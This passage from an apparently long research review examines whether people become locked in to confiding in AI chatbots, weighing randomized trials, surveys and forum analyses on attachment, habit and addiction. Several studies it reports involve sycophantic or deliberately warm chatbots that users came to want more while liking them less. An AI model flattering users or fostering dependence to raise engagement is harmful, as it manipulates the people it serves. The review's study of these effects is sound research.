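Some psychologists are skeptical for a different reason. They think researchers have been too quick to describe people's bonds with AI as attachment or addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by the clinical psychologist Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

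Their conclusion depends on strict definitions. In attachment theory, a person is attached to someone if she wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and feels distress when separated from them. The woman who opens a chatbot after quarreling with her sister meets the second condition, but that alone does not make her attached, and neither does thinking of the chatbot as humanlike or enjoying its company. Use is problematic when a person loses control over the habit, lets it crowd out other priorities, or carries on despite conflict and harm, so using a chatbot for reassurance is not in itself a disorder.

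One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used the companion app Replika. It found that 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These figures are equally consistent with Replika helping lonely people and with it keeping them lonely by substituting for friends. They provide little evidence about whether users lose control of their use or feel distress at separation.

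The review has limits. Impram and colleagues lost the records of their first search and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which they describe as non-exhaustive. Two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed. The search ended in 2025, and the studies cover technologies as different as care robots, scripted chatbots and modern AI.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official clinical diagnosis, although many researchers borrow the criteria for gambling or gaming. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder. This agreement adds limited support, since the reviews presumably draw on many of the same studies. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement,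 and reported findings*, examined 22 empirical studies and rated 16 as weak evidence of causation, six as moderate and none as strong. Studies this weak could easily miss a real addiction, so they don't justify much reassurance.

People can also be locked in without being clinically addicted. The planner in Becker and Murphy's model never loses control, and someone acting out of habit may feel no distress. Either could still let friendships lapse and find them hard to recover. The clinical evidence is a good reason not to call ordinary users addicts, but it doesn't show whether they would be better off relying less on AI.

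### People who leave

The excitement of a new technology often fades. If people use a chatbot for comfort partly because it is new, many will stop on their own. *Human-AI attachment* cites research on companion robots in which unmet needs were an important reason people gave them up early. Some users of Character.AI quit within a year, and some trials found that weeks of chatbot use did not harm people's social lives.

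Quitting also creates a selection effect that can make it look as if users become more attached over time. Suppose 100 people start using a companion app. Each month, 80 of them have a 30% chance of leaving, and the other 20, who like it more, have a 2% chance. These chances never change. In the first month, 24% of users leave. In the seventh month, 12% of those remaining leave, and in the thirteenth, only 4% do. The rate falls because most of the people who liked the app less have already left.

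But high quitting rates don't rule out lock-in. In the example, about 17 of the 100 people still use the app after a year. Nearly all of them are from the group that liked it more, and some could be locked in. People who quit one app may also move to another, so researchers have to follow people across apps to find out whether they have stopped relying on AI.

### What would prove the skeptics wrong

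The skeptical view makes predictions on each of the four questions that divide it from its rivals.

| Question | What skeptics expect | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Does an early experience change later choices? | People who talk to an AI by chance soon choose much as others do | The difference lasts for months after the conversations stop and doesn't shrink |
| Do people keep using AI because they value it? | They leave when it gets worse or something better turns up | They carry on although they rate an available alternative higher, or pay to limit their own use |
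| Does AI replace time with other people? | It mostly fills gaps when nobody is available | People assigned to use AI see less of their friends, and still do so after the trial |
| What happens when access ends? | They go back to living as they did before | They have fewer people to turn to than similar people who never relied on AI |

A short follow-up can't answer the first question, because the effect of a push takes time to fade even when there is no lock-in. Researchers need at least two later measurements to see whether the difference is shrinking.

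Researchers testing for lock-in also need to look beyond averages. Suppose a trial leads 2 in 100 participants to have 20 extra conversations a month and leaves everyone else's use unchanged. The average rises by only 0.4 conversations a month, which the trial could easily miss. A skeptic might then report that there is no lock-in, although that would be true of only 98 in 100 participants.

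## Does early experience with AI change later choices?

Heckman used urns to show that researchers can't tell whether past use changes people just by watching what they choose, and need to randomly assign the first choice to find out. In an experiment of this kind published in August 2026, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either a stranger or a chatbot, then asked whom they would pick next time.

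### Five minutes with a stranger or a chatbot

The participants were American adults who had signed up for online studies. Each described a significant emotional experience from the past month, good or bad, and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their preference, and told them truthfully which it was. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the next. The human listeners got the same instructions as the AI, to be supportive and empathetic.

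Most people preferred the AI, 70% in the first experiment and 63% in the second. They expected it to be much less judgmental than a stranger and almost as supportive. People who preferred a human expected a stranger to be no more judgmental than an AI and 2.2 points more supportive on a seven-point scale.

After talking to an AI, 70.1% of people said they would choose an AI over a human stranger the next time something significant happened, compared with 45.5% of people who had talked to a human. The gap appeared both among people who had first wanted an AI and among those who had first wanted a human. Shi and colleagues based these figures on 944 people, not counting the listeners.

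It would be easy to conclude that the AI won people over, but most of the gap came from the other group. The number of people in each group who had chosen AI beforehand makes this clear:

| Talked to | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| A human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

The people who had talked to a person changed their minds most, and they moved toward people. The first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger", but that difference would have affected both groups alike. The gap between the two groups' changes, about 19 points, is therefore still a fair estimate of how much the partner mattered. How much of that gap came from the appeal of the AI is harder to estimate, because no group skipped the conversation. A "stranger" sounds less inviting than a fellow participant,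 so the new wording probably pushed people toward AI, if it had any effect. In that case, talking to the AI attracted even fewer people than the table suggests.

### What the conversations taught people

Before and after the conversation, participants rated what it was like to confide in their partner. Among people who talked to the AI, ratings of its support rose by 1.07 points out of seven, or 0.91 standard deviations, which is a large change for five minutes. Those who had wanted a human ended up rating the AI's support as highly as the people who chose AI had rated it beforehand. Expected support was also the strongest predictor of whom people initially chose, so one conversation could plausibly change a later choice by raising that expectation.

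People who talked to a human, by contrast, found strangers less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.23 points, but no more supportive. Those who had wanted a human rated the support 0.69 points lower than they had expected. Many people had avoided strangers for fear of being judged, and a short conversation they had not chosen corrected that fear. This is the hot stove effect in reverse, and it happened with human partners as well as with AI.

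Even among people who had wanted a human, those who talked to an AI were more likely to choose AI afterward than similar people who talked to a human. They rated the conversation no higher for empathy or enjoyment, though they did rate it higher for satisfaction. Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got one rated the conversation higher than those who got a human, by 0.72 points for empathy and 1.22 for satisfaction. The researchers used another AI model to score the transcripts, and by that measure the AI's replies were equally empathetic whether people had wanted an AI or a human, so wanting an AI made the same kind of reply feel better.

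### How much the laboratory result can bear

The human listeners were a weak alternative to the AI. They had never met the person they were trying to comfort, and they wrote about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote 57. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if people could turn to a friend instead.

Participants also made their second choice within minutes of the conversation, while it was fresh in their minds. Shi and colleagues note that some people may have answered strategically. Someone who had asked for a human and got an AI might have asked for an AI next time, hoping to get a human.

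The two groups were not perfectly comparable either. The researchers excluded people whose partner disappeared, who had technical trouble, or whose conversation had too few messages. This removed 23% of those in the human condition, counting listeners, but only 11% of those in the AI condition. In the first experiment, whole batches of participants were also assigned to one kind of partner, partly by mistake. But the results changed little when everyone who had a conversation was included, and the gap appeared with both AI models, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain it.

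### A month of daily conversations

To find out whether such shifts occur over a longer period, Shi and colleagues used a trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already described the trial's design and its effects on loneliness in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open topics. The personal group got a daily prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and the non-personal group got prompts such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. The open group could talk about anything.

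On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference, and they could pick more than one. These are the results for the 981 people in the analysis:

| Daily topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
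| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

In the personal group, the share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points and the share choosing a human fell by 10.3. In their paper on stumbling into AI support, Shi and colleagues report these as changes of 11.6% and 10.3%, but the relative changes are a 37% rise and a 12% fall. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that one in ten people swapped humans for AI, because at least 15% of the group chose both at the end, and moving from "human" to "no preference" also lowers the human share. Almost three quarters of the group still chose a human.

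The non-personal group serves as a comparison. Its members also used ChatGPT every day, for nearly as long as the personal group (4.9 minutes a day against 5.1), but their preferences barely changed. Practice with the chatbot was not enough to make people want to confide in it. In this trial, preferences shifted noticeably only when the conversations could turn personal, which bears on the worry that using AI for email will lead to using it for everything else.

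The shift toward AI didn't require many personal conversations. When the researchers used AI to sort the conversations by topic, emotional support made up 43% of them in the personal group and 10% in the open group. At one conversation a day, that is about twelve a month in the personal group and three in the open group. Yet the shift was almost as large in the open group, at 9.5 points. One explanation is that the first few emotional conversations cause most of the shift, as the learning rule predicts. Another is that people in the open group raised personal matters when they needed help, and so learned more from each conversation than people who were answering a prompt.

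Shi and colleagues also had AI models count 13 behaviors in the conversations. Twelve of these were linked to choosing AI more and humans less at the end, after allowing for people's first answers. Among the AI's behaviors, validating the user's feelings had the strongest link with choosing AI. Participants whose chatbot did this one standard deviation more often than average had about twice the odds of choosing AI, which would raise a 30% chance to about 46%. Expressing affection and empathy had nearly as strong a link. Asking for personal information was not linked to either choice.

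These links are much weaker evidence than the comparison between topics, because nobody randomly assigned the behaviors. A chatbot validates feelings when a person mentions them, and people who shared problems, asked for support or described their feelings were also more likely to choose AI at the end. Someone who was already warming to AI may have opened up more and received more validation as a result.

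### Who was left at the end

The trial enrolled 2,539 people, and the analysis covers 39% of them. The rest didn't finish the first survey, skipped daily conversations, used the chatbot too little or missed later surveys. The researchers planned these exclusions in advance, but people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were presumably more likely to skip the sessions and so be excluded.

There is a sign of uneven dropout. Random assignment should make the groups similar at the start, yet 31.6% of the personal group chose AI on the first day, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the three groups were about the same size, chance would produce differences this large only about once in 300 trials. Uneven dropout could easily produce them. Suppose 400 people start in the personal group and 100 of them would choose AI. If 84 of the other 300 quit because they don't want to discuss their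 lives with a chatbot, 100 of the remaining 316 would choose AI, which is 31.6%.

After Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, the personal group's odds of choosing AI at the end were still about three times those of the non-personal group. But this adjustment can't fully correct for people dropping out. People who chose a human on the first day may differ in how open they are to changing their minds, and if the less open ones were more likely to leave the personal group than the non-personal group, personal conversations would look more persuasive than they were.

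A British trial by Kirk and colleagues lost far fewer people than the American one, with 89% of its 2,028 participants finishing four weeks of conversations. Those who discussed emotional topics ended up wanting AI companionship more than those who discussed politics, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. The question was different, but this finding makes it more likely that the American result is real, though perhaps smaller than it looks.

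Neither trial had a group that spent the month without AI, so the 28-day trial can't show how ChatGPT use in general affected people's preferences, only that personal and open conversations affected them differently from non-personal ones. The researchers also didn't observe whom people actually turned to, and someone who chooses "chatbot" on a survey may still go to a friend or relative.

The trial did record one behavior, how long people used the chatbot. Participants could talk for longer than the five-minute daily minimum, so their use should have grown if each conversation had made the next one more appealing. It averaged 5.3 minutes a day and hardly changed over the four weeks. But participants may have treated the minimum as a target, as people tend to do in paid studies. The stable average could also hide growth among a few people, since the heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes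 a day.

### Does the effect last, and does it beat other influences?

The evidence that one conversation has a lasting effect is weak. Kirk and colleagues found that a month after a single session with AI, people who had discussed an emotional topic wanted AI companionship 2.7 points more than those who had discussed politics, a difference that could be due to chance. The study compared two kinds of conversation with AI, not AI with a person, so it doesn't contradict the five-minute experiments. But it gives no reason to think the gap in those experiments would last a month.

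Repeated conversations with AI can shift whom people prefer to ask for advice, even when the alternative is close friends and family. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks, and rated each week how inclined they were to seek advice from it and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the preference for friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points smaller with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted. The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so it can't be used to measure how far AI of any kind shifted these weekly ratings.

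The AI in this study had no memory of past conversations, but people still felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. A chatbot can therefore become more appealing to someone without storing their history.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the first AI a person tries has an advantage over later ones. They had 500 people talk briefly to the flattering, neutral and challenging AIs in random order and choose one to continue with. About 55% chose the flattering one, and the order made no difference, at least over a few minutes of use.

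Other experiments let people choose repeatedly. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine being in each of 20 sad scenarios. For each one, participants picked a card from a deck labeled "human" or one labeled "AI" and read a caring reply that a person or an AI had really written. In the first two studies, they rated the AI's replies higher by more than 0.8 points out of seven, but still picked the human deck 57% and 58% of the time. A good experience with AI was therefore not enough to make them settle on the AI deck. In a third study, with 16 scenarios and better human replies, participants picked the human deck 62% of the time.

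In the second study, the spread of choices was close to what it would be if past choices had no effect and everyone had a 57.8% chance of picking the human deck each time. In that case, 69% of people would have picked it more than half the time, 14% exactly half, and 18% less than half. The actual figures were 69%, 14% and 16%. If each choice had made the same choice more likely next time, as in the urn where each ball drawn is put back with another of its color, people would have drifted apart, some picking AI nearly always and others almost never. Choices varied more from person to person in the other two studies, which could mean either that choices reinforced themselves or that a minority prefers AI. Cameron described such a minority in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), published in October.

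This is good evidence that choosing a deck didn't make people much more likely to choose it again, but only in that setting. Some participants may have alternated between the decks out of curiosity, which would hide such an effect. Participants were also imagining someone else's troubles and reading a single reply, which is less involving than a conversation. These differences may help explain why most people preferred a human here but an AI in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, where a live stranger might judge them.

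### Which of the four views fits

These results best fit the part of the learned habit view that concerns learning from surprise. Five minutes was enough to change beliefs, people moved toward whichever partner had exceeded their expectations on the point that worried them, and a few emotional conversations in a month shifted preferences nearly as much as a dozen. The results give less support to the part about repetition. People in the non-personal group opened the chatbot just as regularly, but this didn't make them want to confide in it. This is only a partial test, since the habit they practiced was discussing history rather than their feelings.

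The increasing returns view isn't needed to explain these results, because preferences shifted even when the AI had no memory of the user. The rational addiction view has trouble explaining the five-minute experiments, since such a short conversation adds almost nothing to a stock of past use. Orphanides and Zervos's version, in which people learn how a good affects them by trying it, explains these experiments better. But Fang and colleagues found that people in the 28-day trial who talked about personal matters reported slightly less emotional dependence on the chatbot than people in the open group, even though more of them chose AI at the end. Their preferences could evidently shift without a growing craving.

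Skeptics of lock-in can accept nearly all of this evidence. If people underrate AI and a conversation corrects them, choosing it more often afterward is a sensible response to better information, and the first conversation may only give them a head start. Suppose one woman discovers in January that a chatbot is good at calming her down, and her equally stressed colleague discovers this in June. In March they behave differently because of an accident of timing, but by December they behave alike. A follow-up would show the gap closing even though the first woman never changed her mind, so researchers need to check whether the early users or the late ones changed. The gap would last only if the colleague never tried a chatbot, which is possible if she is sure she would hate it.

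Shi and colleagues found path dependence as they define it, since randomly assigned experiences changed what people said they would choose. They did not measure whether the change lasted or left anyone worse off, so this is not yet evidence of lock-in. Their experiments also suggest that people with little attachment to AI can easily be drawn away from it. A single conversation with a stranger, who typed 15 words at a time, cut the share choosing AI from 62% to 45%.

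## Do people keep using AI because they value it?

Someone who opens a chatbot every evening may like it, or may want it without liking it much any more. Kirk and colleagues measured liking and wanting separately in two British trials between April and June 2025, using a chatbot whose friendliness they could adjust.

### A chatbot with adjustable friendliness

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and processes them in many layers to produce a reply. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding in each pair. Relationship-seeking replies contain jokes, expressions of emotion, claims to have had experiences and signs of personal interest in the user. Training adjusted the vector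 until adding it made such replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

The researchers multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. At 1 the chatbot was warmest, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 its behavior was unchanged. Instructing a model to be friendly is easier, but users can override such instructions. In simulated conversations where users asked for a different style partway through, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while a model strongly steered with the vector shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

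The vector that changed the chatbot's warmth also raised its sycophancy score, from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, while its performance on most tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. The trials therefore can't separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 different people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

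### Liking and wanting over four weeks

The table compares people who had a friendly chatbot (settings above 0) with people who had a distant one (settings below 0). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Friendly minus distant | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No clear change |
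| How well it understood them | +10.3 | Fell for both, and faster for the friendly chatbot |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for both, and faster for the friendly chatbot |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

Kirk and colleagues treat the engagement and likeability ratings as liking, and the sadness, which they call separation distress, as wanting. On these measures, people came to like the friendly chatbot slightly less while growing more attached to it. Its engagement rating fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month. The gap between the friendly and distant chatbots shrank partly because the distant one's rating rose by 0.19 points a session.

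Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a friendliness setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was about as friendly as their chatbot at 0.28. Models had been getting friendlier each year, so they were moving toward the setting at which people became most attached.

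### How many people became dependent?

The growth in sadness is weaker evidence of growing craving than it looks, because most of it came in the last week. Each Friday, people rated how far they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were "finished this week". On the last Friday the conversations were finished for good, so people may have felt sadder even if their craving hadn't grown. The six-point difference between friendly and distant chatbots doesn't have this problem, since both groups were losing access.

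Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend in liking and in wanting for each person, and sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The study describes the 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. But this figure includes people who had the distant chatbot, and anyone whose wanting rose and liking fell even slightly. Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% would have shown both. The actual figure is lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together.

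The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who had a friendly chatbot instead of a distant one, one more person showed the pattern. Discussing emotional topics instead of political ones had an effect of the same size. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly chatbot, there was one more case for every 11 people than among those who discussed politics with a distant one. The published odds ratio implies that roughly 27% of the first group showed the pattern, compared with 18% of the second.

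Friendliness and emotional topics together made the pattern about 50% more common. But nearly one in five people showed it after a month of discussing government policy with a chatbot designed to be cold, and few of them were likely dependent on it. Much of the 23.0% is probably due to chance variation in people's ratings and sadness about the study ending.

The researchers also looked for attachment in people's behavior. At the end, they announced that the servers would shut down and offered a last conversation to say goodbye, for no extra pay. Overall, 44% of people accepted. They had reported much more sadness than those who didn't, at 66 points against 36. But friendly chatbots did not get clearly more goodbyes than distant ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

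### What people got out of it

People felt 2.5 points better straight after talking to a friendly chatbot than after talking to a distant one, though this advantage shrank over the month. The friendliness had no detectable effect on their depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connections or general well-being. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but the difference was tiny (0.06 standard deviations) and may reflect a benefit of the political conversations. People who discussed their feelings for a month had about the same emotional health as people who had only one session.

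Memory mostly had no effect on liking, attachment or well-being, though people noticed it. They rated how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 with memory and 33 without. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and a little more conscious, but did not make people want it more. Friendliness may have substituted for memory, since people who had a friendly chatbot without memory still thought it remembered them better than a distant one did.

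A month after a single session with a chatbot, people whose chatbot was friendly were 1.3 points more likely to seek AI companionship than people whose chatbot was distant, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### What the trials can and cannot show

People were randomly assigned within each trial, so the effects of friendliness, topic and memory can be interpreted as causal. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, but those figures come from different trials. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so longer use may not explain the difference. People who felt sadder at the end were more likely to want AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues suggest that use may therefore increase demand, but someone who was already keen on AI companions would score high on both.

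The trials provide little evidence about whether people would have kept using the chatbot on their own. The researchers paid participants £12 an hour, plus a bonus for each week they completed, so the fact that about nine in ten stayed to the end doesn't show that they valued the chatbot or had become dependent on it.

Finding that people want a chatbot more while enjoying it less would not show whether their use is rational or habitual, because the rational planner in Becker and Murphy's model could feel the same way. Better tests are whether people plan ahead and whether they would restrict their own future use.

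### How economists test for this on phones

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested both in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomly chosen group learned that in three weeks they would start earning $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average, up to $150. The payments lasted three weeks.

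| Period | Effect on daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before payments began | Little or no change |
| Three weeks of payments | −56 minutes (39%) |
| First three weeks after payments ended | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

People kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, so past use affects present use, but the effect was fading. If it continued to shrink by about a third every three weeks, only 3 minutes would be left after another nine weeks. This resembles the proportional feedback in the earlier example, where the effect of a push lasts for a while but people end up where they started.

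Like the announced cigarette taxes, the weeks before the payments tested whether people plan ahead. Someone who did would start cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. In those weeks, participants cut down only 12% as much as full foresight implied. Yet their predictions of their own use after the bonus ended were accurate on average. They knew that cutting down would weaken the habit but hardly acted on it.

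To test self-control, Allcott and colleagues gave another randomly chosen group a feature for setting daily time limits on each app. Without being paid to, 78% set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept them to the end of the experiment. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. These results are hard to explain if people use their phones exactly as much as they want to.

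Using these results in a model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. In the model, giving in today also strengthens the habit, so the estimate is higher than the 22 minutes that the limits saved. It depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade, and the participants were people who answered an advertisement early in the pandemic. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective.

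People vary widely around this average. In a follow-up, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) reported that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They put the cost of this overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is small compared with most estimates of what social media is worth to its users. So people can value an app a great deal and still use it more than they would like, and the same may be true of chatbots.

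### What happens when the assigned use ends

Two similar experiments instead got people to use AI more for a while, then followed up with them after the assignment ended.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 Americans to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups did their task on 6.6 days a week. Four weeks after the study, 130 people said whether they had carried on:

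| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Continued at all after the study | 14 of 65 (22%) | 40 of 65 (62%) |
| Still doing it four weeks later | 6 of 65 (9%) | 26 of 65 (40%) |

Most of the people paid to use Replika stopped when the payments ended, as skeptics of lock-in would expect. The Replika and word-game groups also continued at different rates, which they shouldn't have if repetition alone formed habits. But the researchers had asked the Replika users not to share sensitive information, which ruled out much of what people confide, and some people in the other group may already have enjoyed word games. The experiment also doesn't show whether the 9% who were still using Replika valued it or had trouble stopping.

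In a 2024 experiment, 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least 10 minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. Those assigned to use the chatbot became more attached to it during the five weeks but no more dependent on it. A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) reached 114 of the 149 participants for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* and found no significant differences between the groups in dependence, problematic use or motives for using AI.

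This study is the longest follow-up of assigned emotional use described here, and its results are reassuring about five weeks of such use. But with only 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The people who dropped out were also more impulsive and more likely to have had a mental health condition, so the results may leave out those most at risk.

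Researchers have measured what people would pay for AI. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI models and bid for a weekly subscription to each, under rules that made an honest bid their best strategy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid for the chance to use an AI tool on single tasks that paid 50 cents for success. These bids show how much people want AI at that moment, but usefulness and strong habit would both raise them. Researchers could learn more by also asking people to bid on a feature that limits their own use. Someone who would pay $10 a month for a chatbot and another $2 to be locked out of it after midnight values it but has trouble controlling their use.

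### Signs of addiction among companion users

Much of the evidence on addiction to AI companions comes from what users write online. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. The researchers used a language model to find 8,207 exchanges between a person and an AI in these posts and to label the AI's role in each. The most common roles were friend (36%) and romantic partner (31%). They then used the model to check for six signs that psychologists associate with behavioral addiction: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, growing attachment, anxiety after stopping, disruption to the rest of life, and failed attempts to quit.

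Using the AI to change one's mood was the most common sign. Preoccupation appeared in 32% of exchanges with AI soulmates and 29% of those with AI romantic partners. Disruption to people's lives was most common with AIs acting as coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), which suggests practical roles are not necessarily safer than romantic ones. But this may be because people often want a coach when something is already going wrong at work or at home, so their posts mention disruption whether or not the AI caused it.

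These percentages describe exchanges, not people, so they don't show how many users are addicted. People who post about their AI companions are unusual, and from the largest community the researchers included only posts with many upvotes, which may favor dramatic stories. They had no clinical diagnoses and did not follow anyone over time. The model also applied the labels loosely. When one user wrote about sending a companion a picture of a burrito, then blushing and being too distracted to work, the model counted two signs of addiction. Human annotators checked a small sample and agreed with about 80% of the labels for these signs.

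*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) also uses online forums, partly because cases are relatively rare. It distinguishes people absorbed in escapist roleplay, people attached to a companion, and people who can't stop asking questions. The researchers warn against both treating everyday behavior as a disorder and leaving real problems undiagnosed.

Surveys of ordinary users find few serious symptoms. In the one-year follow-up by Suh and colleagues, average problematic use was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 7 of the 114 people scored above the midpoint. Problematic use was more closely linked to using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (a correlation of 0.69) than to how often people used it (0.44). The stronger link is partly due to overlapping questions, since the problematic use scale also includes questions about turning to AI to relieve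 helplessness or anxiety. People who had wanted AI for company or escape a year earlier also had higher problematic use scores, but their motives had barely changed since then, so this could reflect what they were like to begin with.

It is also unclear whether the questionnaires measure the right thing. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing dependence scales did not match young adults' views of whether they were dependent on AI. Those who called themselves dependent used chatbots more often than the others. Some laws on companion chatbots treat long sessions as the warning sign, but the dependent group's sessions were not clearly longer.

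### How the four views do

Skeptics of lock-in can explain why most people stopped using Replika once nobody paid them to, and why five weeks of emotional use had no detectable effect a year later. They have more trouble explaining why people wanted the friendly chatbot more even though it was no more helpful and did not improve their well-being. They could reply that people are entitled to enjoy a pleasant conversation for its own sake.

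Randomized comparisons by Kirk and colleagues give some support to the learned habit view. Friendly, emotional conversations made it more common for people to want the AI more over time while liking it less. The effect was modest, and nobody observed whether these people went on to use AI more. The Replika experiment counts against the idea that repetition alone is enough.

The main problem for the rational addiction view is that phone users have poor foresight. The view could still be right about AI if people think harder about whom they confide in than about opening Instagram. If the increasing returns view is right, a chatbot with memory should become more valuable to its user than one without, but this did not happen over four weeks. But a month of short conversations may be too little history to matter, and the memory consisted of summaries rather than complete records.

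### An experiment that would separate them

The phone experiment could be repeated with people who already confide in a chatbot every week. The researchers would pay some of them to have fewer personal conversations for three weeks, announce this three weeks ahead, and offer others a limit they could set for themselves. The views make different predictions about a typical user:

| View | After the announcement, before payments start | After payments stop | When offered a limit |
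|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Already confides less | Returns to her old level slowly | Has no use for it |
| Rational addiction with present bias | Already confides somewhat less | Returns slowly | Wants it, if she knows her own weakness |
| Learned habit | No change | Returns slowly | Wants it only if she has noticed the habit and dislikes it |
| Increasing returns | No change | Returns quickly, because the chatbot still has her history | Has no use for it |
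| Little lock-in | No change | Returns at once | Has no use for it |

Phone users hardly cut back before the payments began, went back to their old use slowly after the payments ended, and wanted limits. This pattern is closest to the learned habit row, with some temptation added. If chatbot users did the same, that would be good evidence that they use AI more than they would choose to. The researchers would need to count personal conversations separately from work, because a user could earn the bonus by asking for fewer recipes.

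Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that are merely engaging from addictive ones, which people use in the moment but would rather not have if they chose in advance. Researchers could also test which kind friendliness is by asking one group of users on Sunday whether they want a friendly or a businesslike chatbot for the coming week, and letting another group choose each time they open it. If both groups chose the friendly one equally often, people would seem to value it. If people mostly chose the businesslike one on Sunday but the friendly one when they were upset, its friendliness would be a temptation they would prefer to avoid.

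## Does AI take the place of time with other people?

A woman can confide in a chatbot every evening and still see her friends as often as before. But she might say she would rather ask a chatbot for advice than her sister, keep asking her sister but find the conversations less satisfying, or see her sister less. Writers on AI often treat these three changes as one. Each can happen without the others, since people don't always spend the most time with the friends they like best.

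Time with people matters most for lock-in that leaves someone with less human support. Stated preferences can shift within minutes, as they did when Shi and colleagues had people talk to a stranger, but a friendship is harder to restore after three years without a phone call.

### Whom people say they would turn to

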